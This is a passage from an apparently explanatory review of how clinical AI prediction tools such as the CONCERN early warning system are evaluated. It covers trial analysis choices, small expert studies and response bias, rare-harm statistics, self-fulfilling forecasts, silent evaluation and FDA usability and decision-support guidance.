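This probably can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It actually had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths.

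The team also excluded patients who, before any of the outcomes occurred, had an order not to attempt resuscitation or to give only comfort care. That is reasonable for people who were already dying when they arrived. But a yellow circle might prompt a doctor to ask Mr Reyes what care he would want, and if he declined resuscitation, the analysis would exclude him and any later death. The results don't show that this happened more often with CONCERN, but it is a risk whenever a treatment can affect who stays in the analysis.

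Together, these rules seem to have excluded a large share of deaths from the count. The team had expected 37.5 deaths per 10,000 days in hospital when planning the trial, but counted about 13 in the usual-care group. Comparing all deaths in the two groups, including those after an earlier event or a resuscitation order, would show much more clearly how many lives CONCERN saved.

In a later analysis, *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, Lee, Cato and colleagues examined 1,013 hospital stays from the trial that included an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patients from wards with CONCERN were less likely to die and had shorter stays than those from usual-care wards. This is some reassurance, because the opposite would be more likely if CONCERN had only moved dying patients into intensive care. But if CONCERN led doctors to transfer patients who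 were less ill, the transferred patients would die less often even if the transfers helped nobody.

### Which part of CONCERN worked

The trial compared usual care with a package that included the CONCERN model, its coloured circles, training sessions, posters, pocket cards and "champions", staff members trained to help their colleagues. Any of these might have saved lives. For example, a poster telling doctors that nurses' worries predict deterioration might help even without the software.

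Earlier trials suggest that an accurate forecast isn't enough to improve patients' outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of the patients the system flagged died, compared with 1.2% of the others. Yet telling a nurse about the flagged patients made no difference to deaths or transfers. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, warnings went to a rapid response team, staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those in the alert group and 18.2% of the others moved to intensive care.

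CONCERN may have done better because it carries information from nurses to doctors. A nurse who receives an alert about Mr Reyes may already know that he is unwell and still need to persuade a doctor. With CONCERN, the doctor sees a sign of the nurse's concern without waiting for a call. This explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in their models, hospitals and training. To test it, researchers could give some units CONCERN and give others the same circles and training, but base the score on vital signs.

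### Whether clinicians trusted it

The trial measured patient outcomes, not how clinicians used the score, so it can't show whether they relied on CONCERN appropriately. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and physician assistants who had used CONCERN for one to six months at one of the two health systems. The clinicians judged its accuracy mainly by whether it matched their own judgement. One nurse said she would trust it less if it showed a green circle for a patient she was worried about.

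Judging a tool this way undervalues the forecasts that could help most. If Mr Reyes's doctor thinks he is fine and his circle is yellow, she may learn something from it, but she may also decide that the tool is unreliable. Other clinicians minded disagreement less because they treated the score as one piece of information among many. A physician assistant said that colleagues noticed the score but didn't really talk about it, because it sometimes didn't match the patient's condition.

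The interviews also have weaknesses. The participants knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, 14 of the 17 came from one hospital, and none worked in intensive care. Nobody measured whether clinicians neglected patients with green circles, a risk raised in the protocol. Clinicians could have neglected some of these patients even though fewer patients died overall.

Some nurses said they had changed, or would change, what they entered in the record so that the score would match their own view of the patient. CONCERN learned from records made between 2015 and 2019, when no nurse was writing to influence its score. If nurses add comments to turn a circle yellow, the comments may no longer mean what they did in those records. A yellow circle may also lead a nurse to check Mr Reyes more often, and the extra checks may then keep it yellow.

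The developers had foreseen such changes and planned to update the model every three months. After an interim analysis at the first health system, they decided it didn't need updating and used the same version throughout. That is reassuring for the length of the trial, but nurses' habits may change further once they have worked with CONCERN for several years.

### Whether other hospitals would see the same benefit

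CONCERN depends more on local nursing practice than a score based on blood pressure does. Checking a patient every two hours is a sign of worry on a ward where the policy is every six hours, but is routine where the policy is every two. A nurse with ten patients may be just as worried about Mr Reyes as a nurse with four, but have no time for extra checks or comments. His score might then stay green because the ward is short of staff, which is when he most needs someone to notice him. Monitors that send readings to the record automatically could also weaken the signal, although the developers expect nurses to keep adding comments.

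Rossetti and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside urban hospitals in the north-eastern United States, especially in countries with different nursing practices. CONCERN worked at both health systems, which used different record software when the team developed the model. But both systems had supplied data for its development, and the same team built it, introduced it and analysed the trial.

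The team is now extending CONCERN to more hospitals. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists a project on how differences in nursing practice and documentation affect whether the tool works fairly for everyone. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports a grant to adapt it for children's care in places with fewer resources. An independent trial in hospitals that had no part in building CONCERN would be the best test of whether the fall in deaths holds up. It would again need thousands of patients and should count every death.

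## How far the opinions of a few experts generalise

Developers of trajectory tools and similar clinical software often rely on the opinions of a few people, many of them connected to the project. The table covers six evaluations, including the interviews with CONCERN users but not the randomised trial of CONCERN.

| Tool | Who took part | Connection to the developers | Patient data | What the researchers measured | Strongest claim the results support |
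|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajVis (kidney disease) | One nephrologist, plus a survey of physicians and data scientists | Not stated in the abstract | Synthetic records | Comments and opinions | One nephrologist could work with the tool, and the survey respondents liked it |
| DPVis (type 1 diabetes) | Nine researchers, five of them doctors | A year of joint workshops | Real records of 559 people | Opinions in interviews | Experienced researchers found it useful with the developers' help |
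| SepsisLab | Five physicians and a nurse | Colleagues, contacts and people they referred, whose complaints had shaped the design | Ten old intensive care records | Opinions while exploring a prototype | These six liked the design and said they would use its test recommendations |
| AICare (dialysis and twin pregnancy) | 16 clinicians and students | Professional contacts at hospitals where several of the authors work | Ten old records per participant | Workload, confidence, time, accuracy, usability and trust | Participants found the work easier and felt more confident |
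| AI Clinician Explorer (sepsis treatment) | 24 intensive care clinicians | Recruited for the experiment | Four old records per participant, from the MIMIC-IV database | Treatment decisions and ratings | An explanation made the advice seem more useful but didn't noticeably change how often participants followed it |
| CONCERN (deterioration) | 17 nurses, physicians and physician assistants | Users of the tool, interviewed by a member of its team | Their own patients | Opinions in interviews | These users judged the tool mainly by whether it matched their own judgement |

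Groups this small can be very good at finding faults in a display, but they are much worse at showing how clinicians in general would respond to it, because that requires more people, chosen differently.

### Finding faults with five users

The grey band in SepsisLab shows only the uncertainty from missing test results, but a doctor might take it for all the uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose each clinician has a probability p of making this mistake during a session. Each then avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n clinicians working separately all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them reveals the fault is therefore:

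1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one user meets the fault (p) | Found with 1 user | Found with 5 users | Found with 16 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31% | 84% | more than 99% |
| 0.12 | 12% | 47% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 56% |

Five people will probably reveal a fault that affects almost a third of users, but they will probably miss one that affects 1 user in 20. Even a group as large as AICare's would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding the rarer fault.

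The value of 0.31 comes from research on ordinary software. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to 11 studies of products such as a word processor, a calendar and a telephone banking service. People used the product in five of the studies, and evaluators inspected it for faults in the other six. On average, one person had about a 31% chance of finding a given fault. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, based the well-known rule that five users are enough on this average.

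Nielsen's rule is five users per test. He thought that a team with 15 users should split them across three tests and fix the faults it found after each one. A second test shows whether the repairs worked and whether they introduced new faults. SepsisLab's developers tested their prototype once, so they don't know whether a revised screen would be clearer.

Nielsen also limited the rule to people who would use a product in similar ways. He advised testing three or four people from each group when there are two distinct groups, and at least three from each when there are more. AICare's 16 participants included only two nurses.

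Other researchers have criticised the rule because the average hides a lot of variation. In Nielsen and Landauer's own data, a user's average chance of finding a given fault in a suite of office programs was only 0.12, so five users would have found about 47% of its faults. Fifteen people tested that suite and found 145 faults, but 76 of these were each found by only one person. When so many faults are found only once, there are probably others that nobody has found.

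The share of faults that a small group finds also depends on chance. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a test with 60 users and compares random groups drawn from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the faults and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

Faults in the same product also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose half the faults in a display each affect 57% of users and the other half each affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find nearly all of the common faults and 23% of the rare ones. That is about 61% overall, compared with 84% if every fault affected 31% of users. Developers who keep seeing the same few obvious faults may wrongly conclude that they have found nearly all of the faults.

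One of the nine participants interviewed by AICare's developers, a chief physician, told them that the system's summary wrongly reported a digestive disease. If nobody else had noticed the error and the developers had interviewed only five of the nine, chosen at random, they would have had a 44% chance of missing it.

The formula also treats a badly placed button and a misleading risk estimate as equally important. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* describes a method that compares the cost of testing more people with the expected cost of the errors that testing would miss. The researchers applied it to an adrenaline injector and, after 20 people had tried the device, estimated that the best number to test was 100.

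Nielsen and Landauer add the condition that the researcher has to notice when a user runs into a problem. This is fairly easy when someone can't find a menu. But a doctor who misreads SepsisLab's grey band may carry on without hesitation and say the display is clear, so the researcher will learn of the mistake only by asking what the band means.

### Estimating how clinicians in general would respond

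If even one physician misreads the grey band, the developers know that it can mislead, even if that physician is a friend of theirs. To estimate how many clinicians would misread it, or how many would like the tool, they need a group that resembles the clinicians who would use it.

All six clinicians liked SepsisLab's view of risk over time. But even if only 60% of all clinicians would like it, six chosen at random would all like it about 5% of the time. Estimating the true share to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 100 randomly chosen clinicians. Nielsen's page on the five-user rule links to advice to test 20 users when measuring usability.

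Surveying more people doesn't correct a bias in how researchers choose them. Suppose half of all clinicians would like a tool, but 80% of those who know its developers would. A survey of 1,000 clinicians who know the developers would produce a precise estimate of about 80%, which is 30 percentage points too high for clinicians overall.

Manufacturers of medical devices face the same problem. *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2014) describes a gap between manufacturers, who have to control testing costs, and regulators, who want data from representative users.

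### Recruiting colleagues

Clinicians who agree to help with a colleague's project are probably more interested in it than most, and those who work at the same hospital also share software, policies and some habits. Neither SepsisLab's nor AICare's developers compared their participants' answers with those of clinicians they had no connection to, so nobody knows how much these factors affected the results.

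An internal survey may reveal little about a tool. Cheng, Liu and Yeh (2025), in *Could She/He Walk Out of the Hospital?*, describe a system for patients with severe injuries that predicts whether a patient will go home within two months, based on the records of 5,521 patients at a Taiwanese medical centre. They demonstrated it to five pilot users: three nurse practitioners, an intensive care physician and a trauma physician. The published result was a mean satisfaction of at least 4.0 out of 5.

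A mean of 4.0 could come from five scores of 4 or from three 5s, a 4 and a 1, so one of the two physicians could have found the tool useless. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless write that their approach "significantly improves the quality and efficiency of trauma patient care", though they report no measurement of quality or efficiency.

The satisfaction score also doesn't reflect the model's errors, because five people watching a demonstration had no way to notice how often it was wrong. When the predicted chance of recovery is below 50%, staff tell the family to start preparing, for example by contacting long-term care facilities. In the test data, the model failed to predict recovery for about 25% of the patients who did recover. If the test used the same 50% cut-off, staff would give this advice to the families of about one in four patients who later went home.

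### Asking people who helped with the design

A good result from clinicians who helped shape a tool may not carry over to anyone else, because the developers have already adapted the screen to those clinicians' preferences. These clinicians may also want the project to succeed, as DPVis's collaborators had reason to.

A 2021 survey of physicians at two Dutch hospitals offers some evidence, because only one of the hospitals had helped to develop the tool in question. *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (van der Meijden, de Hond and colleagues, 2023) reports their views on software that predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will die or have to return within seven days. Two specialists in Amsterdam had helped to develop the software and colleagues there had tested it, whereas physicians in Leiden had played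 no part, so the researchers analysed the two hospitals separately. Of the 93 physicians they contacted, 64 replied.

Amsterdam's physicians agreed more strongly than Leiden's that AI could support them in their work (p = .006) and that this tool could help with discharge decisions (p = .02). Leiden's physicians cared more about seeing which factors contributed to a prediction (p = .03). But the differences were small. The median answer to all three questions was 4 out of 5 at both hospitals, and the two groups were about equally willing to consult the tool.

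Involvement in the project may not explain these differences. In Leiden, 83% of physicians replied to a paper survey, while in Amsterdam 58% replied to an online one. If the less interested physicians in Amsterdam ignored the survey, the remaining answers would look more favourable even if involvement had no effect.

The hospitals differed more on when to postpone a discharge. The median physician in Amsterdam would postpone it if the predicted risk of the patient dying or returning was 20% or higher, but in Leiden the median was 40%. If the tool predicted a 30% risk, a typical Amsterdam physician would keep the patient in intensive care, while a typical Leiden physician would be undecided. Only about 5.3% of patients die or return, so 30% would be an unusually high prediction, but the researchers hadn't told the respondents this. Developers who had surveyed only Amsterdam might have designed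 their training around the wrong cut-off for Leiden.

People who helped with a design can still find serious faults in it. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with seven physicians in Montreal to choose which of three COVID-19 tools to build. The physicians preferred one that uses chest X-rays to estimate how likely a patient is to need intensive care. Two of the seven commented on an early version, and five later tested the working prototype on three patient cases.

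Physicians called the design elegant, but they wrongly assumed that the score took into account the vital signs and laboratory results shown beside each patient's X-ray. The model used only the X-ray, as pop-up notes on the screen explained. A doctor who made this mistake might give too little weight to a patient's falling oxygen level, thinking that the score already reflected it.

Physicians who knew the project well still made the mistake, so newcomers would probably make it at least as often. This result is therefore more useful than the praise, which is harder to interpret because these physicians had chosen the tool and some had already influenced its layout.

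### Preferring the developer's product

Participants may also favour a product because they think the interviewer made it. *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human-computer interaction) by Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same music video on two identical phones, told the participant that one phone used her new video player, and asked which video looked better.

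The participants were university students and drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis). One interviewer was local, and the other was a foreigner who needed a translator to speak to the drivers.

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the interviewer's video | Preferred the other video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
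| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 56 |

Overall, people were 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's video as the other one. The ratio was 5 for drivers with the foreign interviewer, whose social status was much higher than theirs. For students with the local interviewer, who was herself a graduate student, it was 1.7, and that preference could have been due to chance.

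In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse. Only 1 of 50 students preferred the poor video when the interviewer claimed neither as hers, but 10 of 50 did when the foreign interviewer claimed the poor one. Among drivers, the number rose from 4 to 27 of 50, so most of them preferred the poor video.

Politeness may not be the whole explanation. Participants gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical videos, such as a better frame rate or smoother colours, and Dell and colleagues think many of them sincerely believed the interviewer's video was better. A clinician who gives thoughtful reasons for liking a risk curve may likewise be sincere and still be influenced by knowing who made it.

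The experiment can't show how large this effect is among clinicians, because it used interviews of two or three minutes about a music video and the participants had little at stake. Doctors talking to developers are probably more like the students than the drivers, although a medical student judging a chief physician's project may be closer to the drivers. Some clinicians are willing to criticise. AICare's participants, for example, called its chart "messy".

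Even the students' bias would matter in a small study. Across both interviewers, 49 students preferred the interviewer's video and 25 preferred the other. If six clinicians compared two equally good displays and each had a similar two-thirds chance of preferring the developer's, all six would prefer it about 9% of the time, compared with 1.6% if each were equally likely to prefer either display.

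The word "new" can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically but differed in details such as colour, and one was labelled "new" and the other "old". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" product, and they rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher. The label had less effect on performance, though participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

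Participants in the AICare study knew which display was new, so novelty could explain some of the roughly 12% drop in workload they reported compared with ordinary records. Such enthusiasm may also fade. Van der Meijden and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians became less excited about an AI tool after their hospital introduced it, and they recommend repeating their own survey once physicians have used the tool being studied.

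### When a small study is enough

Researchers who run small qualitative studies have a good answer to much of this criticism. They say that they want to understand in detail how a few people think, that specialists are scarce, and that they never claimed to estimate what all clinicians would do.

Detailed sessions with a few experts can reveal specific problems with a prediction tool. In a Danish study, *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool*, Matthiesen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) tested a forecast of dangerous heart rhythms over the next 30 days in patients with an implanted defibrillator, which detects and treats such rhythms, if necessary with a shock. Seven heart rhythm specialists each spent nearly two hours, on average, working through five old cases. One noticed that a patient's device had recently been reprogrammed to record everything, so the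 forecast for that patient was based on misleading data. Another objected that a risk of 58.6% looked more precise than the evidence could justify.

A questionnaire with 500 respondents could easily have missed both points, because the researchers wouldn't have known to ask about them. It would also have been hard to find 500 such specialists.

American regulators seem to value this kind of detail. According to undated slides published by the National Academies, the Food and Drug Administration expects a qualitative evaluation of a device's safety-critical uses and doesn't accept a target such as 90% of new users programming an infusion pump within five minutes. Some manufacturers had claimed to beat such targets without explaining the risk from the failures they had observed.

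Researchers can defend a small sample by calling the study exploratory when they report what participants did, why they did it and which faults need fixing. Five interviews can show that some physicians thought the score included laboratory results, but not that the tool improves care, which is a claim about people and patients outside the study. A researcher who makes that claim in the paper's abstract can't then answer questions about the sample by saying the study was only exploratory.

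Conclusions from small studies can also be too pessimistic. The Danish specialists changed their decision in only 1 of 35 case reviews after seeing the forecast. Matthiesen and colleagues suggest that such models don't outperform experienced specialists and at best confirm their judgement. But an unchanged decision doesn't show whose forecast was more accurate, and the study's five cases are too few to compare a model with a doctor.

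### Designing a better small study

Developers can improve these evaluations considerably without recruiting hundreds of clinicians. They should start by inviting clinicians from hospitals that had no part in the project, including the kinds who would use the tool. For a kidney forecast, that might mean six general practitioners and six nephrologists. Clinicians who helped with the design can still try early versions, because they are quick to reach and know what the developers intended.

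Someone from outside the team should run the sessions. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the product as much as possible and to ask for facts instead of opinions. If the developers must run the sessions themselves, they can at least avoid saying which screen is theirs. Outsiders can also judge what participants discovered, as the ParcoursVis team planned.

Researchers could gather such facts by giving doctors preset tasks with known answers, such as finding the visit at which Mrs Hall's predicted risk first passed 5%, or saying which measurements the score uses. The second task would have quickly revealed the misunderstanding in Montreal. Every doctor should get the same tasks and no help from the developers.

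The study also needs a comparison condition. The Danish researchers recorded each specialist's decision before and after showing the forecast, and 34 of 35 decisions stayed the same. Yet in 66% of the case reviews, the specialists agreed that the tool had supported their decision. If the researchers had asked only for that opinion, readers might have assumed that the forecast changed what doctors did. The forecast may have been useful in other ways, such as by reassuring the specialists.

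Clinicians are familiar with ordinary records but not with the AI display, so comparing the new display with and without the forecast would be fairer. Sivaraman and colleagues made a similar comparison by showing treatment advice with and without explanations. Researchers should also vary which display clinicians see first and which patients appear in each display.

Researchers should include some forecasts that they know are wrong. All five forecasts in the Danish study were right, although about a third of the model's alarms in earlier tests had been false, so the specialists never faced a false alarm, one of the main problems they would meet in practice. If each of 12 doctors saw six forecasts, two of them wrong, the researchers would observe 24 responses to wrong forecasts. That is too few to estimate an error rate for all doctors, but if the doctors accepted 15 of those forecasts, the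 developers would know they had a serious problem. Detecting rare harms would take far more participants.

A study like this needn't take long. Each session in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* lasted 60 to 75 minutes and included training, ten patients, the questionnaires and, for some participants, an interview. Twelve such sessions would take about 15 hours of clinicians' time.

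Researchers should report all the scores. With 12 participants, they can print every answer in a table, grouped by profession and hospital, and add a confidence interval to any average. They should also report how many people they invited, how many declined, and who had worked with the developers before. The AICare paper already lists each participant's job, years of experience and previous use of AI, and the Danish paper gives the answers to each question case by case. Cheng and colleagues could also have published their five satisfaction scores, which would fit on one line.

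## What claims of safety and effectiveness require

A small study with outside doctors and a few wrong forecasts can show developers where a display misleads people, but not whether a hospital can safely start using the tool, because serious harms are usually too rare to show up with a dozen participants. Forecasts can also be harder to check once clinicians act on them, because those actions can change the outcomes that researchers use to check the forecasts.

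### When no harm appears

In the AICare study, 16 participants each used the tool for five patients, or 80 uses in all. They worked with old records, so no patient could be harmed. Suppose a hospital tried a similar tool 80 times on real patients and saw no harm. If each use independently has a probability p of harming the patient, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that harms 1 patient in 100 would therefore cause no harm in 80 uses about 45% of the time.

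Researchers usually report the highest rate of harm that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 80 uses without harm, the true rate of harm could still be 3/80, or nearly 4%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

In practice, the uses are rarely independent. Whether a doctor understands AICare's large dots or mistakes them for treatment advice, she will probably read them the same way for all five of her patients. In the extreme case, five uses by one clinician provide no more information than one, so the 80 uses count as 16 and the limit rises to 3/16, or about 19%. All eight participants in Xuzhou also judged the same ten patients, so the group saw far fewer than 80 different situations.

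Even a 4% rate of harm would be alarming, because a hospital that makes 30,000 forecasts a year would harm 1,200 patients. At 1 in 500, it would still harm 60. To rule out a rate that high, the hospital would need about 1,500 independent uses without harm.

The rule also assumes that somebody can recognise harm. Some hospital patients die whatever software their doctors use, so a doctor who reviews a death may be unable to tell whether a forecast contributed. Researchers then have to compare death rates between groups, which takes many more patients. If a tool raised the death rate from 0.95%, the rate under usual care in the CONCERN trial, to 1.35%, there would be one extra death for every 250 patients. Researchers would need about 11,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this increase, and more if they randomised whole wards.

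### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Mrs Berg, an invented patient, has advanced cancer with a fast-growing tumour. Radiotherapy can't cure her, but it might give her extra months. Because it has side effects, her hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%. An AI model predicts a 40% chance for Mrs Berg, so she gets no radiotherapy, and she dies after four months. To anyone who checks the model's record, the prediction will look like a success because she had a poor forecast and died.

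The example follows one in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). They point out that fast-growing tumours shorten survival but also respond better to radiotherapy, so a hospital that treats only the patients with the best forecasts treats the ones who benefit least.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the model's apparent accuracy. Suppose the hospital used to give every patient radiotherapy, which raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for those with slow-growing ones.

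| | Forecast | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the forecast decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| Area under the curve | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model now appears better at distinguishing survivors from patients who died, because the patients it predicted would do badly have done even worse.

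Checking calibration would show that something had changed, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients like Mrs Berg and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have improved anyone's outcome. Either the forecasts changed nobody's treatment, or they changed it only where treatment made no difference.

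A hospital could easily respond to the drop in calibration by retraining the model on its new records, since many experts recommend updating a model when its performance gets worse. The retrained model would predict 20% for patients like Mrs Berg and would be well calibrated again. This would remove the only sign of the harm and give doctors even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

A hospital that monitors only the area under the curve could also make the opposite mistake and switch off a tool that is saving lives. If doctors give extra treatment to patients with poor forecasts and it works, those patients survive and the model looks less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider four combinations of earlier treatment (everyone or no one) and new policy (treating patients with high or low predicted risk). A rise in the area under the curve means harm in two of these combinations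 and benefit in the other two.

Their proof covers a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, one treatment, and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are rarely like this, but the simulations produced harmful models that looked accurate even when treatment effects were not extreme. Doctors also do use forecasts to withhold treatment. For instance, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

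The problem could also arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors don't offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and that group includes people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then fall because they no longer get ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, nobody will notice, because none of them receives it.

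A forecast can cause problems even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome to the predicted one from those that change only how it comes about. Mrs Berg might have died within six months even with radiotherapy. In that case, the forecast would not have shortened her life, but her doctors would still have lost the chance to learn whether the treatment helps patients like her.

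As a partial answer, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight, when training a model, to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Developers could also study patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor forecast. Both ideas should help, but doctors may have chosen to treat those patients because they looked stronger than their records suggested. Their results could then be better than Mrs Berg's would have been with the same treatment.

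Asking experts to review the forecasts probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because an oncologist who has seen many patients like Mrs Berg die without radiotherapy would find a 40% chance of survival plausible, or even optimistic.

### Outcomes that are years away

A nephrologist can judge only whether a three-year forecast of Mrs Hall's eGFR is plausible, because nobody can check it yet. A sepsis forecast can be checked by the next morning, although treatment may have changed the outcome.

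Researchers can test a model on old records by hiding the final years and checking its predictions against them, but those patients received the treatments of their time. If the model was trained on people who started dialysis before a new kidney drug became common, its forecast for Mrs Hall may be too pessimistic. Researchers could instead wait five years to see what happens to her, but her doctors could act on the forecast during that time and change the outcome. To separate the effects of doctors' decisions from the model's accuracy, researchers need a comparison group whose doctors don't see the forecast.

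### From silent running to a trial

Hospitals can run a silent evaluation between a favourable expert review and a trial with thousands of patients. They connect the model to their live records but don't show its forecasts to anyone, as Dutta's team did with the new Epic sepsis model.

A silent run can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. An old record may list Mr Novak's lactate result under the time when a nurse took the blood, but on the ward the software may not receive the result until an hour later and must make forecasts without it until then. Staff can also count how many alarms each nurse would have received on a night shift. Because nobody sees the forecasts, they can't influence care in ways that make them come true. The hospital therefore gets a cleaner measure of accuracy than it will get once the tool is in use, but it doesn't learn how clinicians would respond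 to the forecasts.

Next, a few trained clinicians use the forecasts for real patients under close supervision. They could write down their own estimate before opening each forecast. A senior doctor could review every case where the forecast would reduce or delay treatment. The team should agree in advance what would make them stop.

The DECIDE-AI guideline, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a checklist for reporting early studies of AI decision support in live care. Researchers should describe the tool's intended use, the patients, the clinicians and their training, and the software version. They should report how often clinicians agreed with the software, why they departed from it, and whether the developers changed it during the study. The checklist also covers usability and how users' performance changed with practice. On safety, researchers should explain how they looked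 for errors, list the significant ones, including user mistakes, and report any harm to patients.

DECIDE-AI sets no minimum number of patients, so a study can satisfy every item and still be far too small to establish safety. The main value of following DECIDE-AI is that readers can see what went wrong. The sessions with SepsisLab and AICare both used old records, so they don't count as studies of this kind. AICare's developers could now run such a study at the hospitals that use the system.

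The last step is to compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool. Comparing the months before and after its introduction is cheap but unreliable. If a hospital switches on a sepsis forecast in April, deaths may fall because the flu season has ended. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Where such a trial isn't feasible, they suggest smaller clinical studies of the kind DECIDE-AI covers.

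Hospitals get less guidance on these later steps than on choosing a tool. *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools* (Khan, Hoodbhoy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 articles that recommend how to bring AI into clinical care. Twenty-one covered planning, such as the reasons for buying a tool and its cost. Fifteen covered monitoring and evaluation, and only six covered what to change afterwards.

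### What the FDA's tests with users are for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), a revision of its 2016 guidance, the agency recommends how manufacturers should study the way people use devices. The revision mostly updates definitions and paperwork. It doesn't fundamentally change what the agency expects from tests with users, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

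In the main test, called human factors validation, intended users work with the final version of the device in realistic conditions. They carry out critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. In the 2016 text, FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or if differences in their knowledge or experience would affect how they use it. A sepsis forecast for both physicians and nurses might therefore need 30 participants, whereas SepsisLab's developers showed their forecast to five physicians and one nurse.

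The figure of 15 test users comes from the experiment with 60 software users that also cast doubt on the five-user rule. Random groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known faults, and 97% on average. The FDA acknowledges that nobody can calculate the correct number for a particular device in advance and calls 15 a practical minimum.

Its other recommendations would rule out much of what developers of trajectory tools have done. The manufacturer's employees shouldn't take part in testing, except in rare cases where they are the only users. Participants shouldn't think aloud, because people don't do so at work, and the person running the session shouldn't help them. Some time should pass between training and testing, since people forget what they have learned. Researchers should rely on observing whether participants complete the critical tasks, not on their opinions. If someone makes a dangerous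 mistake, the manufacturer can't promise better training without evidence that it works.

The test is meant to find which part of the display led to a mistake, and why, so that designers can fix it. The FDA says it isn't meant to measure how often mistakes happen. It couldn't do this well anyway, because by the rule of three, the true rate of misreading could still be about 20% even if all 15 doctors read a risk curve correctly. The test also doesn't show whether the forecasts are accurate or whether patients benefit.

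### Whether a doctor can check the forecast

Some software for clinicians doesn't legally count as a device, so the FDA doesn't review it before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions the law sets for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without dictating it. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

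The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. Mrs Hall's doctor could probably review a forecast based on age, sex and eGFR. TrajVis's map would be harder to defend, because the FDA wants recommendations to rest on information that doctors can understand for themselves, and a position in a latent space has no clinical meaning.

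The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review when a decision is urgent. It also warns that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The guidance supports this with a single conference paper from 2004. Recent experiments, such as the one in which radiologists followed wrong mammogram ratings, provide much better evidence of over-reliance, though they didn't test the effect of urgency.

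The agency therefore takes very different positions on forecasts that look similar.

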